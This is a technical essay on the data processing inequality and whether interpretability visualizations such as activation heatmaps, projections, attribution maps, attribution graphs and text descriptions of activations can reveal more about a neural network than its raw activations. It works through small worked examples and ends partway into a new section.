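# The data processing inequality and what interpretability visualizations can reveal about a model

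## Activations, visualizations and the measure of information

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and how much observations reduce it. According to the theorem, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. For example, sharpening a photograph may make it easier to look at, but it adds no information about the scene beyond what the camera recorded.

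Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of the work involves turning the numbers inside a network into pictures, interactive displays and short texts. If the data processing inequality covers these, it seems that no picture of a network can reveal anything the numbers did not already contain. That conclusion would matter to anyone who relies on such pictures to check what a model is doing, but whether it follows depends on what goes into the picture and on what "reveal" means.

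### A network with two hidden units

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed factor, adds up the results and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

A standard classroom case is "exclusive or", a function whose value is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Students at the University of Waterloo build it from two input units, one hidden layer of two units, and one output unit. These formulas do the job:

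h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The multipliers and the constant −1 are the weights. In a real network, training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers in the middle column are the activations, which depend on the input. The second and third rows have identical activations, so you can't tell from the hidden layer which input was on, and the output doesn't depend on it.

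Large networks have the same structure. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes the activations of one layer in an image classifier as a block of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the "channel", with each channel responding to some pattern. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and those in later layers to things like a dog's head. A language model has a vector, or long list of activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reduces this to the pipeline x → h → y, from inputs to hidden representations to outputs.

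### What people draw

The most direct picture is an activation heatmap, a grid in which the color of each cell stands for one activation. For the small network, the heatmap would be two colored squares. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues built a tool that summarizes whole channels this way, so a user can spot a channel that is active only for, say, dogs' eyes. Coloring a channel doesn't give it a meaning, though. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues cite a count by Molnar in which 193 of the 512 channels in one layer of VGG, an image classifier, were not interpretable.

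A two-dimensional projection turns each activation vector into a dot and tries to keep similar vectors close together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million images through a classifier, kept one vector of several hundred numbers from each, and laid the vectors out on a plane with the UMAP algorithm. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two must distort the data in some way. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that t-SNE, the other popular algorithm, can draw two distinct clusters from points that were all nearly the same distance apart. It can also draw a single blob from data that split cleanly in two except for one deliberately added point.

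Attribution maps instead score each pixel or word of the input by how much it contributed to the output. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the newer methods either alter parts of the input and measure the effect, or use the derivative of the output with respect to the input. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that people usually display these scores as heatmaps too. This makes them easy to confuse with heatmaps of activations. The terminology adds to the confusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) use "activation map" for the derivative of a layer's activations with respect to the input, which is closer to attribution. Their example, from a sound classifier, highlights the mid-to-high frequencies at which a small change in the sound would change layer 6's activations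 the most.

In feature visualization, the researcher picks a unit, starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to maximize the unit's activation. Without a constraint, this produces fine-grained static that excites the unit but looks like nothing recognizable, so practitioners add one that makes the image more natural. The strongest constraints are models learned from real photographs. They give the most lifelike results, but *Feature Visualization* (2017) acknowledges that it can be unclear which parts of the image came from the network under study and which from the constraint. The technique is still in use, and *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies it to networks trained on microscope images of tissue.

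One can also search a dataset for the real inputs that activate a unit most, instead of synthesizing them. These top-activating examples are a good check on synthesized images. For one unit in *Feature Visualization*, a single optimized image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of images suggested fur texture, as did the dataset examples, which included a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

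Because of mixtures like that last one, many researchers no longer treat single neurons as the unit to explain. They instead train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, and study the entries, which they call features. Features are unnamed at first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or another model names a feature by looking through the inputs where it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Researchers first automated that step in 2023, for neurons of the language model GPT-2.

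A feature dashboard shows the evidence for a feature's label on one page. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) label each feature based on the passages where it is active, the next tokens it makes more or less likely, and the other features it connects to.

The same researchers draw attribution graphs, which are wiring diagrams for a single prompt. The nodes are features, prompt tokens, possible outputs and leftover errors, and each arrow shows the direct effect of one node on another. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name, and each runs through features that promote that word's first letter. Ameisen and colleagues prune a full graph heavily before viewing it. They typically remove nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of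 the behavior the graph explains, and hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain. The features come from a stand-in that the team trained to imitate part of the network, so the diagram represents the original network only indirectly. The diagram also left out why the model moves information from one token to another, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

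Text descriptions are the newest kind. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English and another to rebuild the vector from the English alone. They judge a description by how well the vector can be rebuilt from it because, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. Some descriptions contain confabulations, which are specific claims that are plausible but false. For example, the description for a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

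A paragraph of English isn't a picture, but it does the same job, and "visualization" can stand for all of these.

### Counting bits

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a quantity X, written H(X), measures how uncertain X is before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, two tosses have 2 bits, and a toss of a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains entropy in terms of forecasting. A forecaster assigns a probability to every outcome and then receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Entropy is the smallest average penalty any forecaster can achieve.

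Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after one learns Y. For two fair coin tosses, seeing the first result leaves 1 bit of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. If two such tosses supply the inputs of the small network, the four rows of its table are equally likely. Activations of (0, 0) or (2, 1) identify the input. Activations of (1, 0), which occur half the time, leave two equally likely inputs, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The average is therefore H(X|A) = ½ bit, where X is the input and A is the activations.

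Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) = 2 − ½ = 1½ bits

The network's output, which is either 0 or 1, shares only 1 bit with the input. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. In Chodrow's example, learning the face value of a playing card gives zero bits of information about the color of its suit.

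Mutual information is an average over all possible outcomes, so it describes a method of making pictures, and a single picture can still leave a viewer less certain than before. It also doesn't depend on notation, so it stays the same whether the activations are printed as decimals or as exact shades of gray that can be converted back. It suits activations because it remains well defined for continuous quantities, whose entropy can be negative or change with the choice of coordinates. However, calculating it requires a good estimate of the joint probabilities, which, as Chodrow points out, is usually not available.

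Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. Suppose you pick at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then toss it twice. The tosses always match, so they share 1 bit of information, but once you know which coin it is, they share 0 bits. The information X and Y share once you know W is called conditional mutual information, written I(X;Y|W). Conditioning can also increase mutual information. In the exclusive-or network, the output and the first input share 0 bits, but they share 1 bit once you know the second input, because the output then determines the first input.

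In a Markov chain T → A → Z, Z depends on T only through A, which means that T and Z are conditionally independent given A. Suppose T is a fair coin toss and A is a clerk's record of it, which is wrong one time in ten. Z is a copy of that record made by a second clerk, who never saw the coin and independently miscopies one time in ten. Then A shares about 0.53 bits of information with T, and Z shares about 0.32 bits with T.

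### Three things "more" could mean

The claim that a visualization revealed more than the activations did could be about the input. A person who has only the small network's activations (1, 0) knows that exactly one input was on but cannot work out which. If a picture of the hidden layer showed that it was x₂, that information must have come from somewhere other than the hidden layer. An ordinary example is an attribution map printed over the input photograph, where the reader can see the input directly.

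The claim could also be about the model, including its weights, the steps it goes through, or what it would do with another input. The same activations, (1, 0), don't help in finding the multiplier −2 in the output formula, because h₂ is zero and its product with any multiplier is also zero. Changing the multiplier to +5 would leave the activations and output for this input unchanged, but it would raise the output for the input (1, 1) from 0 to 7. A diagram with the multipliers written on the arrows would show the value directly. Attribution maps also belong in this category, even though they are overlaid on the input, because which pixels mattered is a fact about how the model treats them.

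The claim could also be about the viewer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes raw activations as "not particularly interpretable by people", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call them opaque to a human reader. A scatterplot can make it obvious within seconds that a classifier's shark classes overlap, even though the overlap was already present in the numbers. Mutual information doesn't measure this benefit because it assumes a reader who can carry out any calculation. Usable information drops that assumption and measures what limited readers can extract. Machine readers have limits too, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what a language model trained to describe it can put into words.

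In practice, people conflate facts about a model with how easily a person can follow them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs as a way to "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took toward an output. Here "reveal" refers both to the steps, which are a fact about the model, and to a person's ability to follow them, which exists partly because somebody pruned the graph and drew it well.

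Let T be the fact someone wants to know, A the activations and Z the visualization. Can I(T;Z) ever be larger than I(T;A), and if so, for which facts and which kinds of visualization? Where it cannot be larger, can a person still learn more about T from Z than from A?

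## The data processing inequality and the argument built on it

If a picture depends on T only through the activations, then I(T;Z) can never be larger than I(T;A). This is the data processing inequality:

If T → A → Z is a Markov chain, then I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;A).

The condition concerns how the joint probability of the three quantities splits into factors:

p(t, a, z) = p(t) p(a|t) p(z|a)

In the last factor, the probability of each picture depends on the activations a but not on t. The simplest case is a fixed formula, Z = g(A), such as a heatmap that turns each activation into a color. Some layout algorithms also use chance, placing the dots at random at first, and the chain still holds as long as the random numbers are unrelated to T. Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a Duke University course, sums up the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

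The arrows need not be causal. Xie shows that whenever T → A → Z is a Markov chain, so is Z → A → T. T can even be calculated from the activations, such as whether more than half of them are zero. Anyone who has A can then calculate T, so no picture could add information about T, and the chain holds automatically.

### The proof, and the size of the loss

The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information. Suppose someone learns both A and Z. The total information about T is the same whichever comes first, so there are two ways to add it up:

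I(T;A,Z) = I(T;A) + I(T;Z|A)
I(T;A,Z) = I(T;Z) + I(T;A|Z)

The term I(T;Z|A) is what the picture adds for someone who already has the activations. In a Markov chain it is zero, so setting the two lines equal gives

I(T;A) = I(T;Z) + I(T;A|Z)

Mutual information is never negative, with or without conditioning, so I(T;Z) can't exceed I(T;A). The loss is exactly I(T;A|Z), the information about T that the activations still provide once the visualization is known.

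Without the Markov condition, the same two lines give

I(T;Z) − I(T;A) = I(T;Z|A) − I(T;A|Z)

So a picture can contain more information about T than the activations A do, but only if it adds more information about T from other sources than it loses from A. A picture that adds 2 bits about T from the model's weights and loses 3 bits from the activations contains 1 bit less about T than the activations do.

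The two sides of the inequality are equal when I(T;A|Z) = 0, which means that Z keeps all the information A has about T. In that case T → Z → A is also a Markov chain, and statisticians call Z a sufficient statistic. In an exercise from *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025), someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it n times. The number of heads carries as much information about which coin it was as the full sequence of tosses does, because every order with the same number of heads is equally likely with either coin.

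Reversible recoding, such as swapping decimals for exact shades of gray, also loses nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves this by applying the inequality twice, first to the recoding f and then to its inverse:

I(T;A) ≥ I(T;f(A)) ≥ I(T;f⁻¹(f(A))) = I(T;A)

The two ends are equal, so the middle must equal them too. Rounding, however, can lose information. A heatmap with 256 shades uses the same shade for activations that differ slightly, and if T depends on that difference, the heatmap can't show it.

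### A fair bit through two noisy steps

Suppose a less careful clerk, who miscopies one time in five, replaces the second of the two clerks who recorded a coin toss. T is a fair bit, A is T flipped with probability 0.1, and Z is A flipped with probability 0.2.

When a fair bit goes through a step that flips it with probability δ, the input and output share 1 − h(δ) bits, where

h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

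is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. Z differs from T when exactly one of the two clerks slips, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Therefore:

I(T;A) = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits
I(T;Z) = 1 − h(0.26) ≈ 0.17 bits

The missing 0.36 bits are I(T;A|Z), the value of going back to the first clerk's record after reading the copy.

Someone who guesses from the record is right 90% of the time, and someone who guesses from the copy is right 74% of the time. In 2% of cases the copy is right where the record is wrong, because the second error undoes the first. A single picture can therefore be right where the activations are misleading. But in 18% of cases the second clerk miscopies a correct record, and someone who has only the copy can't tell these cases apart.

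No method of reading the copy, Z, can guess T correctly more than 74% of the time. This follows from Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate based on the uncertainty about T that remains once Z is known. For a yes-or-no fact, Tulsiani's version of the inequality reduces to h(pₑ) ≥ H(T|Z), where pₑ is the probability of a wrong guess. H(T|Z) is about 0.83 bits here, so pₑ is at least 26%.

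The data processing inequality alone only gives an upper bound of 0.53 bits on I(T;Z). "Strong" versions give tighter upper bounds for noisy steps. For a step that flips a bit with probability δ, the version in MIT OpenCourseWare multiplies the bound by (1 − 2δ)². With δ = 0.2, this factor is 0.36, and the bound falls to 0.19 bits, close to the actual 0.17. Such a step always loses some of the information that reaches it, whereas a fixed formula may lose none.

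### Two units and their exclusive-or

A picture can drop a lot of information about A without losing any about T. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations, A₁ and A₂, are independent fair bits. Let T be the exclusive-or of A₁ and A₂, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| What the picture shows | Bits about T | Bits about A₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 only | 0 | 0 |
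| Both units | 1 | 1 |
| One color for the exclusive-or | 1 | 0 |

As with the inputs of the exclusive-or network, either unit alone carries 0 bits about the result, and the second carries 1 bit once you know the first. The chain rule adds these up:

I(T;A₁,A₂) = I(T;A₁) + I(T;A₂|A₁) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

A simpler picture would be a single square that is red when the units differ and blue when they match. The square has only 1 bit of entropy, compared with 2 for the activations, but it contains all the information about T. It gives no information about whether unit 1 is on. How much relevant information a visualization loses therefore depends on what the viewer wants to know.

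The example also shows how a visualization can appear to break the theorem. A researcher who looks through heatmaps of single units, each from a different input, learns nothing about T from them, while the colored square shows T immediately. But the software uses both units to choose the color, so the square should be compared with both units on that same input. In a real layer, a fact may depend on hundreds of units jointly, and a person who says that a picture showed more than "the activations" may have looked at only a few of them.

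### The network is a chain too

The inequality also applies inside the network, where each layer processes the output of the one before. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses it to conclude that the first layer carries no more information about an input's category than the input does, and that no later layer carries more than the layer before it. In networks where some connections skip layers, this holds only if "layer" includes everything the network passes forward.

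*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this and also measures how much information survives. The researchers generated images that each contained 18 of 64 possible colored shapes, then estimated how much information an image model called DINOv2 retains about which shapes are present. The image itself contains all of this information, which amounts to 39.9 bits on their test images. Their best probe, a model trained to extract this information from DINOv2's vectors, recovered 19.4 bits from the single vector that summarizes the whole image. A different probe recovered 36.8 bits from the full set of vectors for separate patches of the image. The true amounts may be higher, since a probe can miss information, but they can't exceed 39.9 bits.

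By this measure, a classifier's final layer contains no more information about what a photograph shows than the photograph itself does, but classifiers are still useful. Buscemi (2016) makes the same point about communication in *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*. Decoding a signal adds no information about the message, but the receiver usually can't read the signal without it. If the inequality alone were an objection to visualizations, it would be an equally strong objection to decoders and classifiers.

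### Decisions instead of bits

People usually look inside a network to help them decide something, such as whether to release a model, and more bits of information don't always lead to a better decision. The statistician David Blackwell worked out a version of the inequality for decisions.

In Blackwell's terms, Z is a "garbling" of A if someone could produce it from A alone, with or without added randomness. Every picture Z in a Markov chain T → A → Z is therefore a garbling of A. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains why a garbling is never more useful than the original. Anyone who has A can run the visualization software on it and then follow any rule for making decisions from Z. So a person with A can do at least as well as a person with Z, whatever is at stake and however likely each value of T was to begin with.

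The converse, that Z must be a garbling of A if every decision-maker does at least as well with A as with Z, is much harder to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for facts with two possible values and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the result for all Bayesian decision-makers, with any prior beliefs and any measure of loss. These are ideal decision-makers, who update probabilities correctly and then pick the action with the best expected outcome.

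An exercise in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows why the number of bits alone doesn't determine which of two signals is better. In a version adapted to checks on AI models, half of all models have a certain flaw. The first check shows a red light for half of the flawed models and never for a sound one. The second shows a green light for half of the sound models and never for a flawed one. Each check gives about 0.31 bits of information about whether a model has the flaw.

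A cautious company might release a model only if the chance of a flaw is below 20%. The red-light check is worthless to this company. A red light means the flaw is certainly there, and no red light still leaves a one-in-three chance of a flaw, so the company holds the model back either way. The green-light check is useful because a green light rules the flaw out. A company that accepts risks of up to 60% gets twice as much value from the red-light check as from the green-light check.

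Rauh and colleagues show that one signal can carry at least as many bits as another under every possible prior and still be worse for some decision. This can happen between two pictures, so counting bits isn't a safe way to choose between two visualization methods. It can't happen between a picture and the activations behind it, because the picture is a garbling of those activations.

All of this applies only to processing that comes after the activations. Rauh and colleagues describe a channel that transmits one of two states perfectly and gets the other wrong 10% of the time. In their decision problem, swapping the two states before transmission raises the expected payoff from 1.40 to 1.45, because the errors then affect the state where they do less harm. Similarly, editing a prompt before running a model produces new activations, which may be more informative than the old ones.

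### The argument in five premises

The argument that a picture can't reveal anything beyond the activations needs five premises:

1. T is a random quantity with a stated probability distribution.
2. The software computes Z from A alone, apart from any random numbers that have nothing to do with T.
3. The viewer brings no other knowledge about T.
4. To "reveal" something about T means to share mutual information with it.
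5. Whoever made the tool fixed it independently of the model it explains.

Therefore, Z reveals no more about T than A does.

The quantities in the inequality can't be calculated without a distribution for T. If T is certain, H(T) = 0, and both sides of the inequality are zero no matter how good the visualization is. This is awkward for interpretability because a trained network's weights are fixed numbers, yet a researcher may have no idea what they do.

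The Markov chain requires the software to compute Z from A alone. It also requires the tool to be independent of the model. One could treat this as part of the same premise, but stating it separately helps with trained tools, which compute Z = g(A, θ), where θ is the tool's learned parameters. If the tool was trained on the same model, θ may carry information about T, and that information can reach the picture without passing through the displayed activations. This is easy to miss because the user feeds in only activations.

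The other two premises connect the theorem to the ordinary meaning of "reveal". I(T;Z) describes a viewer who starts with only the probabilities of T, but a real viewer combines the picture with side information. Mutual information also assumes an ideal reader, so the inequality does not settle whether a limited reader would learn more from Z than from A.

Textbook treatments of the theorem already contain some of these qualifications. Chodrow lists better visualizations among the benefits of data processing, and adds that information shrinks "in the absence of additional information sources". Buscemi describes the condition as the absence of an external memory, and proves a converse. If no processing of A could reproduce the way Z depends on T, then for some guessing task related to T, the best guess from Z is right more often than the best guess from A. Buscemi notes that the corresponding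 claim is false when ordinary mutual information replaces the probability of a correct guess.

The five premises imply the conclusion, so if a picture reveals more than the activations do, at least one premise must be false. Finding out which one shows where the extra information came from. The easiest things to check are what the viewer is uncertain about and which numbers the software uses to draw the picture.

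## What is uncertain, and what a visualization is computed from

When a fixed trained model runs on a fixed input, nothing is random, so both sides of the inequality are zero whether the visualization is excellent or blank.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, defined information for a message selected from a set of possible messages. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) quotes the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who thought this definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but not a single novel. Kolmogorov's alternative measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it, which requires no probabilities. A version of the data processing inequality holds for this measure, but its error term includes the length of the program doing the processing, so the bound is loose for a visualization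 tool with millions of trained parameters. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. In practice, people keep Shannon's measure and decide what to treat as random.

### Choosing what is uncertain

One option is to keep the model fixed and draw the input at random, as when two coin tosses supplied the inputs of the exclusive-or network. T can then be anything that varies from input to input, such as which animal a photograph shows, but not the value of a weight, which is the same for every input.

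To study weights, we can imagine a population of models. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) treats the trained weights as random because they depend on random starting values, random training steps and the data. We can then ask how many bits of information the weights contain about the training data, which is close to what an auditor wants to know. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) ran a small audit of this kind. They trained two language-processing networks, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them, and T was which network the auditor was looking at. The auditor saw an input and the model's most important sparse-autoencoder features. An ideal reader could get about 96% of the achievable benefit from the top three features. The actual auditor, a language model standing in for a person,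 gained no accuracy from one or two features, 2 percentage points from three and 4 points from five.

The remaining option is to let the probabilities express the investigator's ignorance about a single model. The number of bits then depends on the investigator as well as the model. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) acknowledge a similar dependence in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* Their measure of the information in a network's weights requires the analyst to choose two probability distributions, which they compare to choosing a unit of measurement.

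Suppose an investigator knows everything about the exclusive-or network except the last multiplier, which is either −2 or +5, and considers the two values equally likely. The hidden-layer activations give 0 bits of information about the multiplier, whatever the input, because the multiplier acts after the hidden layer. The input and output together give ¼ bit if all four inputs are equally likely, because the two versions of the network differ only on (1, 1). A diagram with the multipliers written on it gives 1 bit. For a colleague who already knows the multiplier, all three amounts are zero.

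### When the weights and the input are known

Researchers at an AI company usually have the full weights, W, and the input, X. In a network that uses no random numbers, these determine every fact T about the computation, including every activation, so I(T;W,X) = H(T). The bound on a picture Z becomes I(T;Z) ≤ H(T), which is true of any Z, so it doesn't help them choose which pictures are worth drawing. Their difficulty is computing T from numbers they already have.

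Guo and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to show that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation that a fixed formula derives from them. They conclude that anyone who offers such explanations is assuming that people fall short of the ideal. This result doesn't apply to their own audit, where the unknown was the model itself. The features came from inside that model, so they could identify it even if both models received the same inputs.

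Language models are an example of how information can be present but hard to extract. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation vector at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. For the smooth functions that these models use, that distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, which random starting weights have zero probability of landing on. The first case is ruled out because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Training doesn't make the vectors coincide, because a training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't flatten a region with volume onto a set with none.

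The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several real models and found no pair with the same vector. One can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two words identical starting vectors. The exclusive-or network is another, since its hidden layer treats both inputs identically.

In such a language model, I(X;A) = H(X) even when A is a single vector, so a text description of that vector could mention any true detail of the prompt without breaking the bound. Extracting that detail is a separate problem. The search method of Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts from the small language model GPT-2 in 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes for trying tokens in random order, but it needed the activations at every token position. They left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text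 from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem, notes that only one answer is correct and that "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently".

Rounding in a heatmap can also erase differences between prompts. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were only 0.001 apart.

### Infinite information, and estimates that break the inequality

Suppose an input X is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a unit's activation is A = 2X. If we divide the range of A into n equal intervals, learning which interval A falls in gives log₂ n bits about X. The exact value of A determines the interval for every n, however large, so I(X;A) is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that this mutual information is infinite for deep networks in general if their inputs and outputs are continuous.

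*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews the consequences. Drawing the inputs from a finite dataset is one way to keep the information finite. But most networks give every example in a dataset its own activations, so with 512 images, every layer has log₂ 512 = 9 bits of information about which image was the input. The inequality between layers then becomes 9 ≤ 9 instead of ∞ ≤ ∞.

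Computers store a limited number of digits, so the true figure is very large but finite. I(T;A) is also finite when T has finitely many values, because it can't exceed H(T). For example, if T is a yes-or-no fact, I(T;A) is at most 1 bit, however finely the activations vary.

The trouble has mostly affected researchers who tried to plot I(X;A) for each layer during training. Many of them estimated it by sorting the activations into bins. According to *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the true value in the networks they studied was either infinite or constant, so the changes in their plots must have been estimation errors. Geiger explains that such plots show how the activations are arranged in space. For example, if the activations for 512 images form four tight clusters of equal size, the estimate is about 0 bits with very large bins, 2 bits with medium-sized bins,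 and 9 bits with very small bins.

These estimates can rise from one layer to the next, although the inequality means true mutual information cannot. Suppose two equally likely inputs produce activations of 0.1 and 0.2 in one layer, and the next layer multiplies them by 10. With bins of width 0.5, both first-layer values fall in the same bin, so the estimate is 0 bits. The values 1 and 2 fall in different bins, so the estimate for the next layer is 1 bit. This does not violate the inequality, because the second layer is computed from the exact values, not the binned ones. Geiger cites a real case from Schiemer and Ye, in which a layer of 12 units had a higher estimate throughout training than the two-unit layer before it.

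A heatmap also sorts activations into bins, one for each shade, so a heatmap of a later layer can reveal more than a heatmap of an earlier one. The inequality applies only if we compare the later heatmap with the earlier activations themselves.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, used the inequality to test these estimators. For example, adding a more heavily masked copy of an image already in the input should not change the estimate. None of the existing methods they examined passed all their tests on images. *MMG* (2025) reports a newer estimator that passes on small images of handwritten digits. An accurate estimator must pass these tests, but passing doesn't prove that its estimates are accurate.

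Another remedy is to change the quantity being measured. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, recommend adding noise or rounding, which makes the mutual information finite. Its value then depends on the amount of noise, and *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) warns that with simple added noise the result still mostly describes geometry. A picture, though, has a natural level of rounding, set by the differences in shade or position that the screen can display.

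### Everything the software uses

The argument's second premise is that the software computes the picture from the activations A alone, but most visualizations use more than that. Let S be everything the software uses. If T → S → Z is a Markov chain, then I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;S), so we should compare the picture with all of its sources together.

| Visualization | What the software uses | What bounds the picture |
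|---|---|---|
| Activation heatmap | One layer's activations on one input | Those activations |
| Two-dimensional projection | Activation vectors from many inputs | All of those vectors together |
| Attribution map from gradients | The input and the weights | Input and weights |
| Feature visualization | The weights and a constraint, sometimes learned from photographs | Weights and constraint |
| Top-activating examples | A dataset and the unit's activations on it | Dataset and those activations |
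| Feature dashboard | A sparse autoencoder, a dataset, the model and a source of labels | All four together |
| Attribution graph | One prompt, the model and a trained stand-in for part of it | Prompt, model and stand-in |
| Text description by a language model | An activation vector and the describing model's parameters | Vector and parameters |

Only the heatmap fits the premise as people usually picture it, with one set of activations going in and one image coming out. A projection is also computed only from activations, but it combines many vectors, so it can easily reveal more than any one of them does. If the software colors the dots by each image's correct label, the plot also uses information from the labels.

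The table gives upper bounds, and a source matters only if it contains information about T. When the question is about the input to a known model, the weights are constants and add nothing to the bound. To tell whether a picture can contain more information about T than the activations do, one therefore has to know which fact is uncertain as well as what the picture was computed from. Attribution maps illustrate this.

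### An attribution map that beats the activations

The simplest attribution map for an image classifier colors each pixel by the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, notes that these maps tend to be noisy and describes a popular alternative, Grad-CAM, which works on the channels of a late layer. For each channel k, the software averages the gradient of the class score y over all N positions in the channel. It then uses these averages to weight the activations:

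αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The activations Aᵏ come from the layer on display, but the gradients depend on the weights in later layers. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the method's original paper, shows that in networks that average each channel and feed the result straight into the class scores, αₖ is the weight from channel k to the class, apart from a constant factor.

The exclusive-or network is small enough to work this out by hand. Treat each hidden unit as a channel with a single position, and let m be the unknown last multiplier. The output is y = h₁ + m·h₂, so α₁ = 1 and α₂ = m. For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are (2, 1), and the map is a single number:

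map = max(0, 2 + m)

The map is 0 when m is −2 and 7 when m is +5. If these two values of m are equally likely, the map gives 1 bit of information about m, while the activations it is drawn from give 0 bits. In the terms used earlier, I(T;Z|A) = 1 and I(T;A|Z) = 0.

The map can't contain more information about m than the weights and input it is computed from. Together, they contain exactly 1 bit about m, and the map often contains less. For the input (1, 0), the map is 1 whichever multiplier the network has. If −3 were a third possible multiplier, the map for (1, 1) would be the same for −3 as for −2, because the formula replaces negative totals with zero.

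Now suppose the viewer knows the model and T is a fact about the input. The gradients after the hidden layer depend only on the hidden activations and the known weights, so anyone with the activations could compute the Grad-CAM map. The map therefore reveals no more about the input than the activations do, though it can reveal more about the model to a viewer who doesn't already know the weights.

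Maps that go all the way back to the input can show information that the hidden layer doesn't contain. One variant multiplies each input by its gradient. With m = −2, the gradient is 1 for both inputs whether the input is (1, 0) or (0, 1), if the slope of max(0, x) at zero is taken to be 0, as it usually is in software. The map is then (1, 0) or (0, 1), which shows which input was on. The hidden layer has the same activations in both cases, so this information came from the input itself.

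### Why one explanation says little about a complex function

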